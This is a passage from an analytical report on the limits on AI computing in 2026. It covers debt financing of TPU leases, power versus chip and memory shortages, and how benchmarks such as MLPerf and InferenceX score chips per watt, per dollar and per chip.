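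About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs. A company set up for the deal borrows the money, buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the debt. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, backs $30 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom takes over the lease or has the racks sold, and covers most of any shortfall on the $30 billion. Google backs similar loans, totalling $15.2 billion, for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power.

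Interest rates give some idea of how much Broadcom's support matters. The largest part of the TPU debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75%. Another $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not support and which is repaid last, pays 8.5%. At the higher rate, equipment costs about 8% more per year when the cost is spread over five years. Anthropic could probably afford that, so it matters more whether lenders would have supplied the other $30 billion without a guarantee.

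Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for leading AI companies. That seems right for 2026, but the Broadcom deal doesn't show that financing backed by suppliers' guarantees can grow indefinitely. Broadcom's maximum exposure on this deal is reportedly $29 billion, and it and the lenders hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, that could require guarantees of over $500 billion, although the exposure on each deal shrinks as the customer pays. Suppliers' guarantees also make the lenders' safety depend on the same boom that creates the demand.

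Money is more likely to be the limit over a longer period. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is near $1 trillion a year. If the world's AI power capacity kept growing 1.9-fold a year and the cost per gigawatt stayed the same, yearly spending would reach about $3.5 trillion within two years. Few companies could raise such sums without much larger revenues.

### Which shortages a buyer can pay to avoid

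Power looks like the worst shortage if we judge by waiting times alone. The figures below for grid and gas power come from CSIS, those for buildings from Epoch AI, and those for wafers from Chiam and colleagues.

| What a company needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A large AI data centre, starting from empty land | Under 2 years |
| Enough N3 wafers to meet demand | At least 2 years from March 2026 |
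| A gas plant whose owner ordered the turbine in 2025 | About 5 years or more |
| A grid connection in Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years |

But companies can get power in other ways. In Memphis, xAI faced a long wait for a grid connection, so it rented gas generators small enough to move by road. According to CSIS, these generators produce electricity at a far higher unit cost than a large power plant. ExxonMobil has announced plans for 1.5 gigawatts of gas plants that would serve data centres without a grid connection. Companies can also build elsewhere, since training doesn't have to happen near users. CSIS reports that Louisiana and Mississippi, which previously had no data-centre capacity, have attracted projects of several gigawatts.

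Solar panels and batteries, at the roughly 41 cents per kilowatt-hour they cost in Newkirk and colleagues' study, would raise the yearly cost of computing at a site full of GB200s by about 27%. The extra cost is large compared with an electricity bill but moderate next to the cost of a data centre.

Companies that want to generate power on site from gas also face a long wait for turbines. CSIS describes turbine makers whose orders extend past 2028, and Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power* reports that supply chains for new turbines have backlogs until 2030. Patel says that much of Google's capital spending for 2026 goes on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and on future buildings and power contracts. Companies that didn't order early may have to rely on solar power, batteries and smaller generators, so power could become the main limit for them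 later in the decade.

Buyers have no comparable way around the N3 shortage. A chip company that offers TSMC more money can take wafers from another customer, but it can't increase this year's output much. A few designs could move to Intel or Samsung, but moving a design takes time, and both companies lag behind TSMC in technology. Memory is similar. Even at the much higher prices Bernstein expects in 2027, memory makers can't add supply until they have new factory space.

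The best reason to regard chips as the tighter limit in 2026 is that paying more for electricity can bring a site more of it within a year or two, while paying more for advanced chips mostly determines who gets the existing supply.

### What the evidence from late 2026 suggests

Nvidia's statements support the silicon view. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that revenue could double in the next financial year if supply allowed. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, puts the shortfall at roughly $100 billion. At $7–9 million per Vera Rubin rack, that would buy 11,000 to 14,000 racks, enough to fill about 3 to 4 gigawatts of sites by Bernstein's figures. The missing chips would fill less than a fifth of the 20 gigawatts that Patel expects the United States to add in 2026.

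*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70% to about 75%, which is still well short of doubling. It also reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. That would be hard without powered buildings ready for the racks. However, easier installation may explain part of the improvement, and the companies probably chose their best-prepared sites first.

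Nvidia is acting as if supply will stay tight. Kress said its supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion and that rising costs have led it to revise its prices for the next financial year. Nvidia benefits when customers believe its products are scarce, but commitments this large would be an expensive way to create that impression.

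Nvidia is still concerned about power. In September, The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck* quoted Huang as saying that Nvidia tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell around the world". Customers with nowhere to install chips will eventually stop ordering them, so even a supplier that is short of chips has reason to track how many powered buildings will become available.

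The evidence that chips sat idle for lack of power dates from 2025, when CSIS made its claim and Satya Nadella said, late in the year, that Microsoft had chips it couldn't plug in. By 2026 the complaints had changed. Patel says some cloud companies were missing their delivery promises because of delayed data centres, but Chiam and colleagues found that every small cluster they asked about was already rented out, and they conclude that chip supply was limiting the largest buyers. Power probably was the main limit for some of these companies in 2025 and became less important as new sites opened and demand for chips rose.

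Demand is the least certain factor. Kress told CNBC in mid-November that the largest cloud companies still wanted more capacity (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Interim CEO Says Hyperscalers Still Want More Computing Capacity*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. Both reports can be true if the largest buyers still want the newest systems while smaller companies struggle to rent out what they have. If the surplus spreads, demand could be the main limit in 2027, and more wafers would add little useful computing.

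### Different limits at the same time

China has nearly the opposite problem from the United States. Fortune (2025) reports that the technology analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI industry and found that people there no longer debated whether data centres would have enough power. An article by Weijin Research, which the newsletter ruima translated in November 2025, says that China struggles to turn electricity into computing because its own chips are less efficient. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

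Limits also differ within the United States. Northern Virginia has long waits for power, but its links to users are fast, so companies that serve those users keep building there. Texas has plenty of land and lets power plants connect sooner. A company training a model can choose Texas, while one that needs very fast responses for East Coast customers may have to wait for power in Northern Virginia.

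Among AI companies, the limit depends partly on how much computing they were willing to order. Patel says that for about four months, suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay. OpenAI then raised $110 billion, and the doubts disappeared. Anthropic had deliberately ordered less than it might need, to avoid going bankrupt if revenue disappointed, but its revenue then grew much faster than expected. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits and outages.

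Patel's arithmetic for Anthropic shows how quickly such a gap can open. If the company added $6 billion of annual revenue every month for ten months, serving the additional $60 billion of business would take about $40 billion of computing a year. Renting a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need another 4 gigawatts. It had only 2 to 2.5 in total. Spending more wouldn't have closed the gap immediately, because other companies had already reserved most of the new capacity.

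Chip designers also compete with each other for TSMC's output. Nvidia secured its share early, and Patel says this has squeezed Google. A buyer who depends on Google's TPUs could therefore be short of chips while a buyer who uses Nvidia's is waiting for a data center.

When companies have different limits, industry totals can mislead. In the following example, three invented companies make up the whole industry.

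| Thousands of chips | Cloud company | AI developer | Small cloud company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power allows | 100 | 120 | 60 | 280 |
| Money allows | 150 | 140 | 40 | 330 |
| Suppliers will deliver | 120 | 80 | 70 | 270 |
| In use | 100 | 80 | 40 | 220 |

Only 220,000 chips are running, because each company can run only as many as its own tightest limit allows. The industry totals alone would give 270,000, with chip supply as the limit. Delivering 10% more chips to every company would help only the AI developer and raise the number in use by less than 4%.

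The companies could run more chips between them by trading. The large cloud company has 20,000 chips it can't power, and the small one has a claim on 30,000 it can't afford. If the AI developer took 40,000 of these, it would use all its power and the industry would run 260,000 chips. Chip supply would then no longer limit any of the companies. Power would limit the large cloud company and the AI developer, and money would limit the small cloud company.

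Something similar happens in practice when a company rents computing from a competitor. Epoch AI's data list Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, and as one of three users of Colossus 2. Such deals can move computing to whoever values it most within months, far faster than anyone can build a chip factory or a power plant. Long contracts slow this down. Patel says that more than 98% of CoreWeave's computing is on contracts longer than three years, so a company that suddenly needs more has to find it among the small share that becomes available.

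## Choosing and designing chips for each limit

In a November 2026 test, Nvidia's Rubin GPU generated 11 times as much text per kilowatt as the older GB300, 19 times as much per dollar and 28 times as much per chip. The per-kilowatt figure matters most to buyers short of power, the per-dollar figure to buyers short of money, and the per-chip figure to buyers who can't get enough chips. Many ways of improving one of these measures make another worse, so chip designers have to choose which to favor years before buyers do.

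### One test, three scores

The results come from MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports them for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. The dollar row below also uses Ibarra and colleagues' estimated ownership costs of $2.36 an hour for a GB300 and $3.57 for a Rubin GPU.

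| Kimi K3 | GB300 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 | |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 | |
| Tokens per second, each user | 56 | 50 | |
| Tokens per second, total | 2,210 | 41,414 | |
| Power (kW) | 60 | 101 | |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 37 | 410 | 11 |
| Tokens per dollar | 70,000 | 1,305,000 | 19 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 46 | 1,294 | 28 |

The last three ratios determine whether to upgrade under a limit on power (*a/b*), money (*a/d*) or supply (*a*). A buyer limited by demand should instead compare the cost of serving its existing customers.

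All three scores need a stated response time, because total output falls as each user's speed rises. Nvidia required at least 50 tokens per second for each user, but the wait for the first token still differed. A tenth of the Rubin requests waited more than 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300. The GB300 was also handling only one request per GPU, which wastes most of its capacity. A buyer who accepts slower answers should therefore expect smaller ratios. MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result.

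The power figures, on the other hand, favour the GB300. Rubin's figure of 3.15 kilowatts per GPU is its share of the rack's maximum power, while the GB300's figure of 1.25 kilowatts is below the chip's TDP of 1.4 kilowatts.

NVIDIA (2026) reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across three models when both systems handle equal numbers of requests. The gains for training are much smaller. Koparkar puts Rubin's training speed per GPU at up to twice the GB300's, which is only 1.3 times as much work per dollar using the same ownership costs.

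### How InferenceX measures chips

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open benchmark that tests chips from several companies on the same models. For each system, it gradually raises the number of simultaneous requests and records the total output and the speed each user gets. The best settings form a curve that runs from many users served slowly to a few served quickly. A fair comparison of two chips uses their total output at the same speed per user.

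The benchmark then divides output by all-in utility power, which includes cooling and power delivery, or by the cost of ownership:

**cost per million tokens = cost per GPU-hour ÷ (tokens per second per GPU × 3,600) × 1,000,000**

At 350 tokens per second for each user, Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's cost at $4.18 per million tokens. At $3.57 per GPU-hour, that means each GPU produces 237 tokens per second. They also report 70,703 tokens per second per megawatt, which implies 298 GPUs per megawatt, at about 3.4 kilowatts each. Nvidia's planning figure is 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, or 400 GPUs per megawatt. Multiplying SemiAnalysis' output per GPU by Nvidia's chip count would therefore overestimate a site's output by about a third.

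Both figures come from models rather than measurements. SemiAnalysis describes its power figure as a capacity model and takes the costs from another model that it sells. Chip companies and software developers also submit many of the settings, so a chip with more engineers working on it can score better.

The newest part of the benchmark, AgentX, imitates coding agents by replaying 393 recorded sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code with their original timing (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, *AgentX*, 2026). In the tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had a prompt of 88,000 tokens and an answer of 413. Most of each prompt repeats earlier turns, so a system that still has the KV cache from those turns can skip most of the prefill. The older InferenceX tests used fresh prompts of 8,000 tokens, so systems did not need memory to keep a cache between requests.

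### Results for Nvidia, AMD and Google

The latest published comparison of rival chips, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), favours Google. It tested the TPUv7 on AgentX, using the prices that outside customers pay.

- On GLM-5.2, with every chip using 8-bit numbers, the TPUv7 delivered 1.2 to 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's B200 and B300 and AMD's MI355X. Nvidia's chips won when they used 4-bit numbers, at some loss of accuracy.
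- On Kimi K3, it delivered 1.15 to 2.5 times as many as those chips and the GB200, and was competitive with the GB300.
- On Qwen3.5, the TPUv7 at 8 bits beat the GB300 at 8 bits at every response speed. Nvidia's engineers responded with a 4-bit entry, which was still 1.64 times worse per dollar over most of the range.

These are scores per dollar, so they don't tell a power-limited buyer which chip to choose. They also don't include Rubin.

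AMD's results vary widely with the software. In August, Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's on GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second per user, when both used the open serving program SGLang. If servers make up 60% of the total cost, AMD's tokens would have been twice as expensive as Nvidia's even if AMD's servers had been free. Yet with AMD's own serving program, the MI355X beat the GB300 at some speeds on the same model. Few AI companies use that program, according to the article, because it lacks features they need.

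### Nvidia's 50-fold claim

NVIDIA claims that the GB300 delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of its Hopper generation (which includes the H100 and H200), at as little as 1/35 of the cost per token. Both figures are for DeepSeek R1. NVIDIA reports very different gains for the same two generations on other pages.

| Model and test | Output per megawatt, GB300 over Hopper |
|---|---|
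| DeepSeek R1, highest claim | Up to 50 times |
| DeepSeek R1, fixed 8,000-token prompts | Up to 40 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, earlier InferenceX results | Up to 25 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, AgentX | Up to 15 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | Up to 10 times |
| Kimi K3, AgentX | About 80 times |

Quilici and colleagues report results per dollar lower than 35. On Qwen3.5, the B300 was 12 times as good as the H100. On DeepSeek V4 Pro with few simultaneous requests, the H200 was even competitive with the B200.

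The 80-fold gain on Kimi K3 has a lot to do with memory. At about 4.25 bits each, the model's weights fill 1,488 gigabytes, but eight H200s hold only 1,128, so the model has to be split across several servers with slower links between them. Software also matters, because nobody had written the custom programs that Hopper chips need to run this model well, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX*.

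Response speed can change a ratio more than anything else. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an example. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares it with the GB300 on DeepSeek R1.

| Tokens per second per kilowatt of TDP | Jalapeño | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip at its highest output | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 |
| Both at 169 tokens per second per user | 12,258 | 118 | 104 |

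The GB300's top speed in this test was 169 tokens per second, and at that speed it served very few users. At 170 it would have served none, making the ratio infinite. OpenAI had switched off speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The GB300 reached 300 tokens per second on the same model in Ibarra and colleagues' comparison, so the 104-fold gap is due more to the settings than to the chips.

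The age of the older chip's software also matters. Ibarra and colleagues compared Rubin with the GB300 as it performed in July 2026 and the GB200 as it performed in 2025.

| Tokens per second, each user | Rubin over GB300 (July 2026), per megawatt | Rubin over GB200 (2025), per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | About 2 times | Under 3 times |
| 150 | Between 2 and 4 times | About 10 times |
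| 200 | About 4 times | About 6 times |
| 300 | 5.4 times | Not given |

The meaning of "per watt" varies. OpenAI divides performance by thermal design power (TDP), which favours a chip with a low rating. By this measure, Jalapeño leads the GB300 by 1.5 times on Kimi K2.5. But a Jalapeño system with 128 chips draws about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and a GB300 needs about 2 kilowatts per chip if seven racks fill a megawatt. Dividing by these figures instead cuts the lead to about 1.2 times.

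Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in another test the GB300 ran 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt and 57.5 per GPU. Those figures imply about 1,070 GPUs per megawatt, twice as many as a real site could power.

A buyer can turn such curves into one number by weighting them to match how a site uses its power. Suppose a site full of GB300s uses 80% of its power to serve users at low speeds, where Rubin doubles the output per megawatt, and 20% to serve users at 300 tokens per second, where Rubin gives 5.4 times as much. Rubin GPUs could do the same work with 0.8 ÷ 2 + 0.2 ÷ 5.4 = 44% of the power. The site's output per megawatt would rise 2.3 times, which is much closer to the gain at low speeds than to the 5.4 times at 300 tokens per second.

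### The designer's choices

A designer can raise performance in several ways, and each suits some limits better than others.

| Choice | Speed | Power | Cost | Scarce inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger dies at lower voltage | Higher per chip | Less per operation | More silicon per operation | More wafers |
| Fewer bits per number | Higher | Less per operation | Possible loss of accuracy | Less HBM |
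| More HBM | More users at once | Slightly more | Much higher | More HBM |
| Faster HBM | Faster decode | More | Higher | Fewer memory dies pass |
| Larger linked groups | Higher for large models | More for switches | More for the network | Less HBM for weights |
| Separate prefill and decode chips | Higher if the mix fits | Less per token | Idle chips if the mix changes | Can use less HBM |

**Larger dies at lower voltage.** The hypothetical chip from the discussion of power limits draws 1,000 watts at full speed and 850 watts at 90% speed. Putting two such dies in one package and running both at 90% gives 1.8 times the speed of one die at full speed, for 1,700 watts. Work per joule rises by 6%, but output per die falls by 10%, so the design helps a buyer who is short of power but not one who is short of wafers, who would get less total output.

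Jalapeño and Rubin differ in a similar way. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed its chip for output per watt because power limits the company more than money or floor space. Both chips use dies of similar size made with TSMC's 3-nanometre processes.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 |
| TDP (watts) | 700 | 1,800–2,300 |
| Dense 4-bit speed per die (petaFLOP/s) | 13.4 | 17.5 |
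| Dense 4-bit speed per watt (teraFLOP/s) | 19 | 15–19 |
| Memory bandwidth per watt (gigabytes per second) | 22 | 8–11 |

Rubin does 31% more arithmetic per die than Jalapeño, but Jalapeño has at least twice the memory bandwidth per watt, which suits decode. Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in its July results, and about the same output per dollar, although OpenAI supplied the figures and the tests didn't include AgentX.

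**Lower precision.** Using fewer bits per number raises a chip's rated speed. It also saves energy, mostly because the chip moves less data. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues, 2026) puts the energy of one multiplication and addition at 0.1 to 5 picojoules in the arithmetic circuits alone. The whole system uses 10 to 100 picojoules per operation, and fetching a single number from memory can take hundreds.

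Rubin can store weights in about 3 bits each. Each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and 512 weights share one 64-bit table, which adds an eighth of a bit per weight. Kimi K3's weights then shrink from 1,488 gigabytes to 1,094 and fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. Reading the weights takes 26% less time, which speeds up decode, but prefill is no faster because the chip still multiplies at 8 bits. Ibarra and colleagues warn that accuracy will depend on how well engineers choose the table values.

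**More or faster memory.** In the earlier example, a Rubin GPU running a model with 70 billion weights had room for 218 users in its 288 gigabytes of memory and produced 14,500 tokens per second. With 50% more memory, it could hold 362 users, but total output would rise by only 11% because the chip would have to read more data each time it produced a token for every user. Increasing memory bandwidth by 50% instead would raise output by 50%.

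Agents benefit more from extra memory capacity because their caches stay useful between turns. In Quilici and colleagues' test on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a B200 server had room for 22 million tokens of cache and a B300 server for 43 million. The B300 has only 50% more memory, but the weights take up the same space on both servers, so the space left for cache nearly doubled. The B300 could serve more agents at once, but its output per dollar was about the same. More memory therefore helps a buyer limited by chip supply more than one limited by budget.

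Requiring faster memory can also reduce supply. In March, Chiam and colleagues reported that Nvidia wanted Rubin's memory to run at about 11 gigabits per second per pin, but that memory makers struggled to reach that speed without rejecting too many parts. By August, Shan and colleagues put the actual speed at 9.6 gigabits per second per pin.

**Larger linked groups.** Chips joined by fast links can share one copy of a model, so a larger group leaves more memory free on each chip. When eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes each share a copy of Kimi K3, each has 102 gigabytes left for caches. When 72 GPUs share it, each has 267 gigabytes left and can serve about 2.6 times as many users before its memory fills up.

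Links between chips use power and add to the system's cost. In Meta's GB200 racks, the chips that connect the GPUs use a sixth of the power. Shan and colleagues estimate that the network linking up to 2,048 Jalapeño chips makes up about 10% of the system's cost. Smaller models may not benefit enough to justify this. On MiniMax M3, which has 432 billion weights, ordinary eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers outperformed Nvidia's 72-GPU racks per dollar, partly because the software for the racks was not yet well tuned.

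**Separate chips for prefill and decode.** Nvidia now sells a chip for decode alone. In *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, Peddie describes a system with 256 processors that keep data in on-chip SRAM, and reports more than 3,400 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion weights. Nvidia plans to pair the system with Rubin.

OpenAI decided against separate chips for prefill and decode because the balance between them keeps changing. Suppose 100 general chips can do 100 units of work, and specialised chips are 30% faster at their own stage. Fifty of each kind can do 65 units of prefill and 65 of decode, a total of 130 when the work divides evenly. If prefill grows to 70% of the work, the prefill chips limit the total to 93 units, and more than half of the decode capacity sits idle. The general chips do more in total whenever either stage exceeds 65% of the work.

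### Why TDP rises while performance per watt improves

Nvidia's chips draw more power with each generation, yet do more work for every watt.

| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDP (watts) | 700 | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| Dense 8-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 1.98 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 8-bit speed per watt (teraFLOP/s) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

From the H100 to Rubin, TDP rose 3.3-fold and 8-bit speed rose 8.8-fold. Much of the rise in TDP comes from packaging two compute dies together in Rubin, where the H100 has one, so power per die rose only 1.6-fold.

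Larger packages also reduce the power used outside the chip for each unit of computing. In Meta's plan, each GPU needs about 780 watts for other equipment. Suppose a designer doubles both the speed and the power of a 1,000-watt chip. The chip's performance per watt stays the same, but total power, including the other equipment, rises only from 1,780 to 2,780 watts, so the site's output per watt rises by 28%. The real gain would be smaller because a faster chip needs a faster network.

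Rubin's highest power setting is an exception. Going from 1,800 to 2,300 watts lowers the chip's rated speed per watt, so the higher setting helps only buyers with power to spare.

### The highest price for an efficient chip

Suppose a new chip is exactly as fast as the old one but needs only *b* times the all-in power. A power-limited site can then hold 1/*b* times as many. If *R* is the yearly revenue per chip and *H* the annualised hardware cost of an old one, the site is equally profitable with either chip when

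**R − H = (R − highest hardware cost of a new chip) ÷ b**

Costs per watt cancel out, as they do when an owner replaces old chips. Rearranging gives

**highest hardware cost of a new chip = H + (1 − b) × (R − H)**

The buyer will pay the old price plus a premium equal to the share of power saved times what an old chip earns above its own cost.

Suppose the old chip is a GB200 that costs $48,000, including its share of the server and network, or $11,500 a year over five years. The new chip uses a third less power. As before, customers rent each GPU for 70% of all hours.

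| What the buyer counts | Yearly revenue per chip | Highest price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing, at $6.75 per GPU-hour | $41,400 | $89,500 | $41,500 |
| Extra computing, at $3.38 per GPU-hour | $20,700 | $60,800 | $12,800 |
| Only the electricity saved | Not needed | $49,700 | $1,700 |

A GB200 uses about $1,200 of electricity a year, so cutting its power use by a third saves about $400 a year. When power is scarce, the same cut lets a site run 50% more chips, which is worth up to 25 times as much as the electricity saved.

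The premium depends on rents staying high for five years and on the buyer having no other way to get power. With solar panels and batteries supplying power at 41 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner could build more space for ordinary GB200s instead of buying the new chips. This would cost about $3,400 a year, including the building, for each new chip replaced. Once such power is available, the premium can't exceed about $14,000, however high rents go.

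### Sellers' margins and in-house chips

This arithmetic helps explain how Nvidia can sell a B200 for about five times its production cost. Buyers compare the price with what they expect to earn by running the chip on their limited power. The price can fall anywhere between the production cost and the chip's value to buyers, and competition determines where.

Nvidia's claims suggest that it shares the gain with its customers. If output per megawatt rises 50-fold and the cost per token falls 35-fold, equipping and running a megawatt must cost about 1.4 times as much. The corresponding claims for DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, 15-fold and 10-fold, imply 1.5 times. These figures are rough because the two "up to" claims may refer to different response speeds. SemiAnalysis argues that AI developers now capture nearly all the value that AI creates, which would mean that chip sellers still charge far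 less than the ceiling.

Large buyers can demand better terms. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes equity rebates of up to 105% for OpenAI, which suggests that the AMD shares OpenAI receives could be worth more than the chips cost.

Buyers can also make their own chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) gives lower costs, more supply and less dependence on Nvidia as the usual reasons. Suppose a chip like the B200 costs the same $6,400 to make, and a company gets it through a design partner such as Broadcom for twice that. The company saves about $19,000 compared with buying a $32,000 chip, so a $1 billion design programme pays for itself after about 52,000 chips, roughly enough to fill a 100-megawatt site. Only companies that buy chips on this scale can expect to recover the cost.

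A cheaper chip can be a bad choice when power is short. Paying $19,000 less for each of 50,000 chips saves about $230 million a year. But if the chip delivers 20% less work per watt, the 100-megawatt site loses about $410 million of revenue a year at $6.75 per GPU-hour, or $210 million at half that rent. An in-house chip therefore has to be nearly as efficient as Nvidia's, and many attempts fall short. Shan and colleagues note in their Jalapeño article that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own chips for much longer than OpenAI without success.

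### Output per wafer and per gigabyte of HBM

When factories can't make enough chips, the designer's aim changes to

**output per wafer = working chips per wafer × delivered speed per chip**

According to Chiam and colleagues' figures, the phone-industry wafers that would yield 0.7 million Rubin GPUs could instead yield 1.5 million TPUv7s. By rated 8-bit speed, a Rubin equals 8.8 H100s and a TPUv7 equals 2.3, so those wafers could provide 6.2 million H100-equivalents as Rubins or 3.5 million as TPUv7s. Rubin thus provides about 1.8 times as much computing per wafer, even though the TPUv7 has beaten other Nvidia chips on performance per dollar. When wafers are scarce, making more of the cheaper chip could reduce total computing.

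A wafer shortage also reverses the case for running large dies at low voltage. The two-die package in the earlier example gives up 10% of its output per die, so a designer short of wafers would run both dies at full speed and accept the higher power draw. Salvaging imperfect dies also becomes more valuable. OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip to keep working with faulty cores and memory channels switched off.

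If memory is the scarcer input, the measure becomes output per gigabyte of HBM. Rubin and the B300 both carry 288 gigabytes, so Rubin's gain over the B300 is the same per gigabyte as per chip, up to twofold in training. Rubin Ultra, with about four times as much memory, would need to do about four times as much work to match Rubin's output per gigabyte.

Designers can reduce the HBM a system needs by storing weights in 3 bits, linking more chips together so that they need fewer copies of the weights, and moving idle caches to ordinary memory. In the AgentX test, a B200 server found 73% of its repeated tokens in HBM and nearly 20% more in ordinary memory. But AI servers are also making ordinary memory scarce, so moving caches there only shifts part of the shortage. Nvidia's newest racks have three times as much ordinary memory per CPU as the previous generation.

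### When the limit changes before the chip arrives

OpenAI began work on Jalapeño in mid-2024 and finished the design in November 2025. Shan and colleagues call that extremely fast, but they expect production to increase gradually through 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year. By then, more than three years will have passed since the designers chose output per watt as their goal. Since that choice, the industry's main shortage has moved from packaging and power to wafers and memory, and weak demand could be the next limit.

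A design can lose most of its value when the limit changes. In the pricing example, a buyer with scarce power would pay up to $41,500 more for a chip that uses a third less power. If chips become the limit and power is plentiful, that premium falls to $1,700, because the more efficient chip adds no computing. Suppose the efficient design costs $15,000 more to build and there is an even chance that power will still be short. The average premium is then $21,600 at the higher rent, which covers the extra cost, but only $7,250 at the lower rent, which does not.

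Designers can reduce the risk by making a chip less specialised. OpenAI uses one chip for both prefill and decode, which protects it against changes in the workload. Jalapeño's cost per token is also close enough to Rubin's that the chip could still be useful if power became plentiful. Nvidia leaves part of the decision to customers, who can run the Rubin GPU at either 1,800 or 2,300 watts.

Buyers can spread the risk by mixing chips. Lyu and colleagues modelled two sites that could use both a fast chip, which draws up to 700 watts and costs £26 a day, and an efficient one, which draws up to 400 watts and costs £8.50 a day. The cheapest plan used both kinds at both sites. Optimising the number of each chip, instead of fixing it in advance, cut the daily cost by 6.5%.

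ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia's engineers, speaking at the Hot Chips conference in August, ranked a chip's useful life, the time between interruptions and tokens per watt above raw speed. A chip that stays in service for six years may operate under several different limits, and its design can suit only some of them.
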